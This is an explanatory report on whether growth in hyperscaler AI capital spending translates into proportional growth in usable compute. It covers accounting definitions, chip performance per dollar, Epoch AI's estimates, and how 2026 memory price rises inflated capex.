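# Does growth in AI capital spending produce proportional growth in usable compute?

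## What capital spending and usable compute are, and what "proportional" means

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as land, buildings and machines, rather than on running costs such as wages and electricity. The most closely watched capex figures in AI are those of the hyperscalers, the few firms that run the largest data centres: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and usually Oracle. Their combined capex grew by about 70% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Training and running AI systems takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, so forecasters often treat growth in capex as growth in compute, and sometimes as a sign of how fast AI will improve.

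Capital spending does not automatically become usable compute. A dollar of capex may pay for an AI chip, an electrical transformer, or a warehouse unrelated to AI. The chip may cost more than last year's, and it may sit in storage until the building has power.

### What the money buys

The biggest cost of an AI data centre is the computing hardware inside it. Racks of servers hold accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The racks also hold ordinary processors, memory, storage and network gear. Other costs include the building, cooling plant, substations, backup generators and fibre cables. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else.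 The investment firm Bernstein, whose estimate appears in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimates that generators and turbines make up about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, uninterruptible power supplies 4% and cooling another 4%.

Accelerators account for only part of the $30 billion. In one parts list that Epoch AI cites, a complete server with eight Nvidia H100 chips costs about 38% more than the chips alone. If that premium held for all the computing hardware, accelerators would make up roughly half the cost of the data centre, and less after subtracting the cost of the network between servers.

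A hyperscaler's capex covers more than AI data centres. It also includes the machines behind email, search and video, and Amazon's includes its warehouses. Companies give only rough breakdowns. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to spend around 60% of its 2026 capex on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment, but "servers" includes those that do no AI work. None of the companies states what portion of its capex goes to AI.

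Companies also define capex differently, mainly in how they count leases, such as those for data centres. Accountants treat some long rental contracts, known as finance leases, much like purchases. The asset goes on the tenant's books when the lease begins, although the tenant has paid little cash. Under an operating lease, the rent is a running cost. Epoch AI found that, in the capex figures they give on earnings calls, Microsoft counts new finance leases and equipment it has not yet paid for, Meta counts the principal it repays on finance leases, and Alphabet and Oracle count only the cash they pay for property and equipment.

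The choice of capex measure can change the reported growth rate. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft nearly doubled its spending on property and equipment, to $39 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Its total capex rose only about 30%, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion, according to Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. The rest of the total, which on Microsoft's definition is mainly new leases and unpaid bills, must have shrunk from about $15 billion to about $6 billion. Microsoft had forecast $50 billion for the quarter. It said it fell short because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. This kind of capex can therefore fall because a landlord is behind schedule,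 even if the tenant's plans haven't changed.

To compare companies, Epoch AI uses their regulatory filings to add cash spending on property and equipment to new finance leases. To assess whether the companies can afford this spending, it uses cash spending alone, because it is comparing money out with money in. Neither measure includes operating leases. The sums left out are large. Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $969 billion in future lease payments committed by hyperscalers at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not yet begun. Compute obtained through an operating lease adds nothing to a company's capex, so a shift towards renting makes each dollar of capex look more productive than it is.

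Capex also includes the full price of a chip in the year of purchase, whether the chip lasts three years or seven. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre instead spreads capital costs over the life of the equipment and adds running costs. In that model, the site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### How an accelerator is made

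An accelerator begins as a design from a company such as Nvidia or Google. A foundry, nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, prints many copies of the circuit on a silicon wafer, a thin disc that is then cut into separate chips, or dies. The process node, a manufacturing generation named for a nominal size such as 5 nm or 3 nm, largely determines how many transistors fit on a die and how much energy each operation takes. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC then places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin piece of silicon that connects them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes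 TSMC's version, CoWoS, which today's leading AI chips rely on. The finished package goes onto a board, the board into a server and the server into a rack, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. The usual rack for Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs).

### How compute is counted

Engineers rate an accelerator by the number of arithmetic operations it can perform each second, usually in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). The rating depends on the precision of the numbers. As a rough rule, halving the bits in each number doubles the rate, so ratings are comparable only at the same precision. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's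 TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

These are theoretical ratings, and Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy. A chip reaches its peak only while data arrives as fast as its arithmetic units can use it. When a language model writes a long answer, the chip has to move a lot of data for each operation, so the arithmetic units sit idle for part of the time. *RPU* (2026) describes how long outputs and tight limits on delay reduce the share of a GPU's capacity that is used. That paper promotes a rival chip built around memory, but Epoch AI also says that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, frequently limits inference, the running of a trained model.

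The measured growth rate can therefore depend on the unit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an analysis by Jason Li in which the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Capex is a flow, measured in dollars per quarter. Compute can be measured as a flow, the chips that arrive in a period, or as a stock, all the chips in existence, and the two can grow at very different rates. Suppose a company starts buying a million H100-equivalents every year on an unchanged budget. Its stock doubles in the second year, grows by half in the third and by a third in the fourth, even though its spending hasn't grown. Capex should therefore be compared with the flow of compute. Epoch AI publishes both kinds of figure: the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024,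 and total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Its stock figure doesn't subtract retired chips, and it counts all the chips that suppliers have delivered, including any not yet plugged in.

### From dollars to usable compute

The path from spending to compute fits in one line:

> usable compute added = capex × share spent on accelerators × performance per accelerator dollar × share switched on × share of peak achieved

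Capex times the accelerator share gives the dollars spent on AI chips. Performance per accelerator dollar converts those dollars into peak compute, measured in H100-equivalents. Multiplying by the share switched on excludes chips still waiting for a building, a network or electricity, and multiplying by the share of peak achieved converts rated performance into work done. The equation is true by definition, so any disagreement is about the values of its factors. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that Epoch AI split the growth of AI supercomputers in the same way, into 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times the performance per chip, for combined growth of about 2.6 times a year.

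Performance per accelerator dollar depends on the price the buyer pays, which includes the chip designer's profit and varies between buyers. In Epoch AI's sales data for late 2024, an H100 costs $25,000, while Google pays about $4,060 for a TPU v6e with 93% of the H100's peak rate, or about $4,400 per H100-equivalent. Part of the gap arises because Google's price is what it pays its supplier, Broadcom, and excludes Google's own design work. Still, a company that moves its orders from Nvidia to its own chips can substantially raise performance per accelerator dollar without any advance in chip-making.

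The share switched on can vary sharply from quarter to quarter because spending and use happen at different times. A company pays for land and substations well before the chips arrive, and it may not switch on the chips until the year after it buys them. The share can even exceed 100% in a quarter when a backlog clears, but it is more stable when measured over a few years.

A worked example shows how much the smaller factors matter. Every number in the table is invented.

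| | Year 1 | Year 2, weak case | Year 2, strong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $100 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Share spent on accelerators | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| H100-equivalents per $1 million of accelerators | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Peak compute bought (H100-equivalents) | 2.00 million | 3.50 million | 5.85 million |
| Share switched on | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| Share of peak achieved | 40% | 40% | 40% |
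| Usable compute added (H100-equivalents) | 0.64 million | 0.98 million | 1.99 million |
| Multiple of year 1 | | 1.5 | 3.1 |

In the weak case, the company spends a larger share of its budget on buildings and power, chip prices rise as fast as chips improve, and more of the new hardware sits idle for lack of electricity. The share of the budget spent on chips and the share of new hardware with power each fall by no more than an eighth of their previous values, but doubling spending still buys only about 50% more usable compute. In the strong case, a better generation of chips arrives, the buildings already exist, and doubling spending buys three times as much usable compute.

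The factors also affect one another. If every hyperscaler doubles its budget in the same year and the factories cannot double their output, prices may rise, lowering performance per dollar. The extra spending would then buy less compute than it would have at the old prices.

### Three meanings of "proportional"

In the strictest sense, "proportional" means that each dollar of capex buys the same amount of usable compute every year, so doubling the spending doubles the compute. In the identity, this means the product of the last four factors stays constant. Because chips keep getting better, that can happen only if something else, such as higher prices or idle hardware, offsets the improvement.

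People who follow the chip industry often assume instead that a dollar buys more compute each year, and they call growth proportional if that improvement continues at its past rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. If spending doubles in a year, that trend gives about 2.6 times as much compute, provided the other factors in the identity stay constant.

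Others compare how fast spending and compute have grown and expect the ratio between the two growth rates to stay the same, which economists call a constant elasticity. Epoch AI found that the acquisition cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months and their performance every nine. Performance therefore doubled about 1.44 times for each doubling of cost.

Those supercomputer figures fit the steady trend just as well. If cost doubles every 13 months and performance every nine, performance per dollar doubles about every 2.4 years, close to the 2.5 that Epoch AI reports for chips. As long as spending grows at an even pace, a steady trend and a constant elasticity fit the data equally well. Their predictions differ when the pace of spending changes. The table applies each meaning to the figures above and gives the compute added in a year as a multiple of the year before.

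| Growth in spending | Constant ratio | Steady trend (32% a year) | Constant elasticity (1.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| 70% | 1.70 | 2.24 | 2.15 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.64 | 2.72 |

At 70% spending growth, near the recent rate, the last two columns are almost equal. At 20% they are far apart, so people who agree on the figures can disagree about whether growth was proportional. If spending rises 20% and the compute added rises 58%, someone who takes "proportional" to mean a constant ratio would say that compute has grown much faster than spending. Someone who means a steady trend would say that growth is proportional, as usual. Someone who means a constant elasticity would say that the old relation has broken down, because it predicted a 30% rise in compute added.

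The steady trend is probably the most useful of these for forecasting because it separates progress in chips from the size of the budget. Constant elasticity implies, as the top row shows, that a dollar would stop buying more compute if budgets stopped growing, which is awkward because chip designers would presumably keep working on better chips. A reader who sees that capex is up 70% and concludes that compute is up 70% too is assuming a constant ratio, usually without noticing.

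## Spending growth and compute growth from 2023 to 2026

Compute grew much faster than capital spending from 2023 to 2025, though the margin varied. Buyers worldwide acquired about 40 times as much AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025 as in the first quarter of 2023, while their spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold after inflation. Both multiples come from adding up Epoch AI's quarterly table. Hyperscaler capex rose only about fourfold over nearly the same period. Compute outgrew capital spending mainly because buyers put more money into chips in 2024 and because chips provided much more computing power per dollar in 2025.

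### Where the growth rates come from

Capex is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because companies report it to regulators. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, including new finance leases, and that this spending has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Cash spending alone grew at about the same rate, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* reports that four companies spent $416 billion in 2025, up 66% from 2024. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the same total for 2025 but a lower one for 2024, so its growth rate is 73%.

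Chip companies rarely say how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the amount of compute sold, as its *Methodology* explains. For Nvidia, it takes the company's reported quarterly AI computing revenue, splits it between chip models using what executives say on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and estimates a price from the production cost plus Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it has, and for Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

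Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide one check on this method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs. If Huang's numbers are right, the model counts slightly too many Hopper chips and too few Blackwell chips, and may understate the compute sold in 2025.

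The estimates for other suppliers are weaker. In January 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36% and its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, because it now thought Google had moved to newer models sooner. Two months later, it cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because of a disclosure from Amazon. Corrections like these barely affect the worldwide trend, since Nvidia sells most of the compute. An error in the assumed Nvidia prices would matter more. If Blackwell chips cost 10% less than Epoch AI assumes, buyers got about 11% more of them for the same money, and performance per dollar was also about 11% higher. The compute and performance-per-dollar estimates therefore can't be used to check each other.

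By this method, the compute sold each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the 2.5-fold rate in early November 2026. In January 2026, Epoch AI had published a higher rate of 3.3-fold a year, which it described as growth in total capacity. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, the researchers had fitted that trend to the compute sold each quarter since 2022, so it included the surge of 2023, which the newer rate leaves out.

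Part of the growth in counted compute from 2023 to 2024 comes from wider coverage. Epoch AI's database begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other companies. Chips from AMD and Huawei made up about a ninth of the compute counted in the first quarter of 2024 and none in the quarter before, though both companies were already selling AI chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. Usable compute would grow as fast as sales, only a few months later, if this delay is constant, but more slowly if the delay is getting longer.

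### How performance per dollar grew

To measure what a dollar buys, Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by their combined price:

> performance per dollar = sum of (rated performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 chip models. Rated performance here is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, which makes ratings at different precisions comparable. A steady trend fitted to the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025 grows 49% a year after adjusting for inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Without that adjustment, the rate is 45%, which is the better comparison for company capex figures because they aren't adjusted for inflation either.

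Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. Individual chips hardly changed in value. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave about 25% more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023, and part of that gain was inflation. The average rose because buyers switched from Hopper chips to Blackwell. At the end of 2024, 61% of spending still went to Hopper chips, including the H20, a weaker version for China. A year later, 79% went to Blackwell.

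Once nearly all buyers have switched to a new generation of chips, the gain from switching stops until the next generation arrives. Average performance per dollar rose by more than 20% in some quarters of the changeover, but by only 2.5% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Even if all fourth-quarter spending on Blackwell chips had gone to the GB300, the better of the two main versions, the average would have been only about 6% higher.

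Epoch AI's estimates use a single price for each chip's whole life, except for the H100, so they miss later discounts and increases. They also leave the designer's profit out of the prices of Google's and Amazon's chips but include it in Nvidia's, which is partly why a TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. The effect on the 2025 average was modest because Google and Amazon spent far less. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 together accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of compute.

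### One year led by spending, one by better chips

Epoch AI's quarterly table lists the spending on each chip and the chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Multiplying these two figures for each chip, adding up the results, and dividing by $26,000 gives the compute sold in the quarter in H100-equivalents.

| | Q4 2023 | Q4 2024 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
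| Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | $15.5 billion | $38.5 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Multiple of a year earlier | | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | 0.89 | 1.29 | 2.32 |
| Multiple of a year earlier | | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Compute sold (H100-equivalents) | 0.53 million | 1.91 million | 5.38 million |
| Multiple of a year earlier | | 3.6 | 2.8 |

Chip spending grew by about 150% in the first of these years and by 56% in the second. Compute growth slowed only mildly, because performance per dollar improved much faster in the second year. If it had improved at the first year's rate, compute would have grown about 2.2-fold in the second year instead of 2.8-fold.

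In 2023, by contrast, the table shows that spending accounted for all of the growth in compute. Between the first and last quarters, chip spending roughly quadrupled while performance per dollar fell slightly. Compute also quadrupled, equivalent to the sixfold annual rate for that year.

### Why 70% and 45% appear to explain everything

Combining 70% capex growth with a 45% improvement in performance per dollar gives 1.70 × 1.45, or about 2.5, which matches the rate at which Epoch AI finds compute growing. The match alone does not show that compute growth is simply capex growth multiplied by chip improvement. Epoch AI used a looser version of this calculation in May 2026, when it argued that 70% growth in AI spending, with chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, suggests that compute will grow roughly two- to threefold.

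The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the three rates cover different periods. The capex trend runs from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 and the price trend from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, while the compute trend starts in 2024 and continues into 2026. Over 2024 and 2025 alone, compute grew about threefold a year in the quarterly table, so the match would disappear if all three rates covered the same months. The capex and compute figures also cover different buyers. The capex figure is spending by five American companies on chips and much else, while the compute figure includes chips sold to anyone, including Chinese firms and smaller cloud companies.

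For the leading supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year, faster than hyperscaler capex, and performance per dollar improved more slowly, by about 30% a year. Together, these again imply that compute grew about 2.5-fold a year.

Annual totals show that compute does not always grow in proportion to spending. The table below compares worldwide chip sales, from Epoch AI's data, with hyperscaler capex, from Vanguard.

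| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | $154 billion | $241 billion | $416 billion |
| Worldwide spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
| Compute sold (H100-equivalents) | 1.3 million | 5.0 million | 15.7 million |
| Compute sold per $1 million of hyperscaler capex | 9 | 21 | 38 |

The growth in the last row is informative, but its level means little because hyperscalers don't buy all the chips. Compute per capex dollar rose about 2.4-fold in 2024. Chip spending tripled that year while capex grew 56%, so chip spending roughly doubled relative to capex, and performance per dollar rose 23%. In 2025, compute per capex dollar rose about 1.8-fold because performance per dollar rose 91%. Chip spending grew 63% that year, slightly less than capex.

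The 2024 jump will be hard to repeat. At the end of 2022, hyperscalers were spending little of their large budgets on AI chips, so they could buy more chips without spending more overall. Total capex fell slightly in 2023, from $159 billion to $154 billion, while quarterly chip spending quadrupled. By 2025, worldwide chip spending was equal to almost half of hyperscaler capex, and accelerators are only about half the cost of an AI data centre. There isn't much left to divert from other uses, so extra chip spending now has to come mostly from larger budgets.

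### Faster spending in 2026

Forecasts and company budgets for 2026 rose during the year. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the five companies would spend $770 billion that year if the 70% trend continued, but noted that company statements and analysts pointed to a lower figure. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for the year's capex rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported a Financial Times count showing that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

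The totals vary with the companies and months included. FactSet (2026) expected all five hyperscalers to spend more than $690 billion, which is less than the other counts give for four, but it was counting fiscal years, and Microsoft's ended in June. Vanguard's figure for 2026, which relies partly on forecasts, is $777 billion, 87% more than in 2025. Its chart shows growth falling to about 40% in 2027 and close to zero for the rest of the decade. If that happens, nearly all further growth in the compute sold each year will have to come from better or cheaper chips.

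Actual spending in mid-2026 was close to the top of this range. *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that the five biggest cloud companies raised their spending on property and equipment by 87% in a year, to $181.5 billion in the June quarter. If compute sold was still growing 2.5-fold a year, compute per capex dollar was rising by about a third a year (2.5 ÷ 1.87 = 1.34). At the 77% growth the four companies planned, the rise would be about 40%. Both are well below the 80% rise in 2025, because spending growth had accelerated and compute growth, on this assumption, had not.

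Even a third may be too high, because compute growth in 2026 has probably been slower than the 2.5-fold rate. That rate is an average since 2024, and compute grew faster than that through 2025. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown but says it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had not yet booked any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

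That lull allows a rough estimate from the other direction. If performance per dollar stayed at its end-of-2025 level, it would still have been about 18% higher in the June quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, because the switch to Blackwell was only partly complete in mid-2025. If chip spending also grew as fast as capex, compute sold would have grown about 2.2-fold and compute per capex dollar about 18%. Epoch AI's price estimates stop at the end of 2025, so the assumption about performance per dollar can't be checked yet. Chips may have become more expensive in 2026, particularly as memory prices rose.

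It is also uncertain whether chip spending kept pace with capex. Chen calculates that Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was 26.8 cents per dollar of their capex in the June quarter, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. The fall could mean that the companies were spending more on buildings and power equipment ahead of the chips, which would lower the compute bought per dollar for now. It could also mean that they were buying more of their chips from other suppliers. That may raise the compute bought per dollar, since at Epoch AI's prices a dollar spent on a TPU v6e buys two and a half times as much peak compute as a dollar spent on a GB300.

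At least some of the money did go elsewhere. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip was also about 20% more powerful, so their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. All the AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide in the last quarter of 2024 came to 1.9 million. Production shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, began in Broadcom's fiscal third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, so the average chip may well become even more powerful. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in that quarter was $16.7 billion, more than three times that of a year earlier, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the next, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Those sums also include chips for other customers, such as OpenAI.

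Compute per capex dollar therefore probably still rose in 2026, by between a fifth and two-fifths. It would have fallen only if compute sold had grown less than 1.87-fold, and Epoch AI has reported no growth that low. But hyperscaler capex is also becoming a less complete measure of spending on AI chips. CRN reports that Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and that the first $35 billion, for Anthropic, closed in June. Like leased computing, chips bought with that money probably add to the compute sold without adding to any hyperscaler's capex.

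## How shortages turn extra spending into higher prices

Higher prices for components, mostly memory chips, probably account for nearly a third of the growth in capex that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. The four companies planned to spend 77% more than in 2025. At 2025 prices, the increase would have been closer to 50% or 55%. The size of this price effect depends on memory's share of the spending, and estimates of that share for 2026 range from 30% to 47%.

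### What happens when factories can't make more

The elasticity of supply measures how strongly production responds to price. It is the percentage change in factories' output divided by the percentage change in price. If factories make 20% more when the price rises 10%, the elasticity is 2. If they can't make more at any price, it is zero.

Suppose factories can make 100 memory modules a year and buyers have $100,000 to spend on them, so each module sells for $1,000. The next year, buyers have $170,000 to spend, but the factories can still make only 100 modules. The price rises to $1,700, and the buyers spend 70% more for the same number of modules.

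Usually factories can make at least a little more. Spending is price times quantity, so if the elasticity stays constant at *e*, an increase in spending divides between the two as follows:

> multiple of quantity = (multiple of spending)^(*e* ÷ (1 + *e*))

The table applies this to a 70% rise in spending.

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in quantity | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 66% |
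| 0.5 | 19% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% |

Memory was near the top of this table in 2026. Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To The Memory Crisis* quotes a press report on Micron's sales of DRAM, the working memory of computers. In the quarter to late May, Micron's DRAM prices rose over 60% from the previous quarter, while its shipments rose by a low single-digit percentage. If shipments rose 3%, the elasticity was about 0.05.

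Even when total output is fixed, hyperscalers can get more memory by outbidding other buyers. Servers now make up 60% to 70% of memory demand, up from around 30% before the AI boom, according to a Jefferies estimate cited by Fortune (2026). Makers of phones and games consoles have had to pay more or go without. The server share can't keep growing at this rate for long, since servers already take most of the supply.

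### The argument that capex overstates compute growth

The argument has three premises: component prices rose steeply, those components take a large share of capex, and buyers got no extra performance for the higher prices. If all three are true, the part of the budget that went on higher prices is simple to calculate:

> cost of higher prices = spending on the component × (1 − 1 ÷ multiple of price)

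If memory prices double in a year, a company that spends $60 billion on memory gets what $30 billion would have bought a year earlier. The other $30 billion adds to capex but not to compute.

The market research firm TrendForce tracks the contract prices that memory makers negotiate with large customers. Its *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) reports that server DRAM prices rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and forecasts a further rise of about 270% during 2026. It also reports that prices for the NAND flash solid-state drives that data centres use for storage rose 35% in the second half of 2025, and forecasts a further rise of 235% during 2026.

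Revenue forecasts also suggest that memory prices are rising much faster than output. In May 2026, TrendForce forecast that worldwide DRAM revenue would roughly quadruple that year, to $618.7 billion. Even if makers shipped 25% more memory, the average price would have to more than triple for revenue to grow that much. Shipments may grow by less than 25%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the number of wafers going into DRAM production was growing only 6% to 8% a year, although newer processes also fit more memory on each wafer.

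However, the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which goes inside an accelerator's package, hardly rose. TrendForce's quarterly figures in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) show ordinary server DRAM prices rising 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53% to 58% in the second. They show no change in the price of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, from the second quarter to the end of the year. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reports that analysts forecast a similar gap in January, expecting 2026 prices to rise 54% to 116% for ordinary DRAM, depending on the maker, and only 1% to 22% for HBM.

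In 2026, prices rose most sharply for the memory around the accelerators, such as the DRAM attached to a server's ordinary processors and the drives that store its data. In the identity from the first section, this mainly lowers the share of capex spent on accelerators, because the rest of the server costs more. It doesn't directly lower performance per accelerator dollar.

### What the companies say they paid

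Microsoft (2026) gave the clearest figure. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in April that the company would invest roughly $190 billion in calendar year 2026, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. That is 13% of the total. She said she gave the price effect separately to help investors judge volumes.

Microsoft's capex forecast has since fallen, mostly because of an accounting change. In July, Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases, which are not included in capex. This change alone lowered the forecast to about $175 billion, and Hood said the company's investment plans were otherwise the same. Martin reports that the forecast was about $170 billion by October.

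Meta raised its 2026 capital spending forecast to between $125 billion and $145 billion in the same week as Microsoft's April announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026) reports that Meta blamed "higher component pricing this year, particularly memory", as well as the cost of land, power and skilled workers. The midpoint of the range rose by $10 billion, and Advisor Perspectives' *AI's Big Guns Have a Serious Inflation Problem* reports that Meta attributed most of that to components. The $10 billion excludes any price rises already included in Meta's previous forecast.

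Amazon left its budget unchanged that week, although its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said memory costs had "skyrocketed", according to index.vn. If a company keeps its budget the same while prices rise, it buys fewer parts, and the inflation doesn't show up as higher capex.

Early in 2026, the investment bank RBC Capital Markets expected the top hyperscalers' combined spending on data-centre memory to rise from about $107 billion in 2025 to $237 billion in 2026, according to Business Insider's *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks* (2026). RBC attributed about $98 billion of that $130 billion increase to higher prices and the rest to larger purchases.

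RBC's figures imply that the companies would buy 16% to 30% more memory at prices 70% to 92% higher. These are ranges because analysts can count the price increase on the additional memory as either price or volume. RBC made its estimate when TrendForce expected DRAM prices to roughly double in 2026. Prices have risen much more since then, so RBC's $98 billion figure may be too low.

### Why estimates of memory's share differ

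Estimates of memory's share of hyperscaler capex differ much more than estimates of its price. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put memory at about 8% of hyperscaler capex in 2023 and 2024 and forecast about 30% for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). Deloitte also cites a projection of roughly 30% for 2026, rising to 36% in 2027. TrendForce forecasts 47% for 2026 and 68% for 2027.

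The different dates of the estimates probably explain much of the gap. SemiAnalysis published its figure in April and expected DRAM prices to more than double in 2026. TrendForce published its shares in August, after several months of steep price increases. Between those dates, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised the forecast for the 2026 memory market from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion, a 61% increase. If memory starts at 30% of a budget and its cost rises by 61% while other costs stay the same, its share becomes 41%.

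The estimates also cover different companies. TrendForce's capex forecasts cover the world's nine largest cloud providers, according to EMSNow, while the hyperscaler figures usually cover four or five American companies. It is unclear which companies RBC counted. Its memory figure would be 40% of the roughly $600 billion Business Insider gives for four companies. But RBC also said the $130 billion increase was about 45% of total capex growth, which implies growth of about $290 billion. The four companies' capex would have grown by only about $190 billion, from $410 billion, so RBC must have used a larger group or a broader measure of capex. If it counted five companies and their finance leases, memory's share would be about 30%.

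The mix of equipment also matters, because a company that mostly buys ordinary servers will spend a much larger share of its hardware budget on memory than one that mostly buys accelerators. SiliconANGLE puts memory at 65% to 70% of the cost of the parts in a data-centre server, while Deloitte puts it at about a quarter for high-end AI racks, where accelerators cost far more than anything else. An analyst also has to decide whether to count the HBM inside an accelerator as memory or as part of the chip.

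Microsoft's statement fits a memory share of about 30% of capital spending better than 47%. At 30%, Microsoft would spend $57 billion of its $190 billion on memory, and if prices had doubled on average, about $28 billion of that would be due to the increase. That is close to the $25 billion Microsoft gave for all components. At 47%, it would spend $89 billion on memory, of which about $45 billion would be due to higher prices if they had doubled, or about $60 billion if they had tripled, as TrendForce's revenue forecast suggests for DRAM. However, Microsoft didn't say which earlier prices it used for comparison. If it used the prices it expected in January rather than those it paid in 2025, the full effect is larger than $25 billion. Microsoft also made its forecast before some of the year's price increases.

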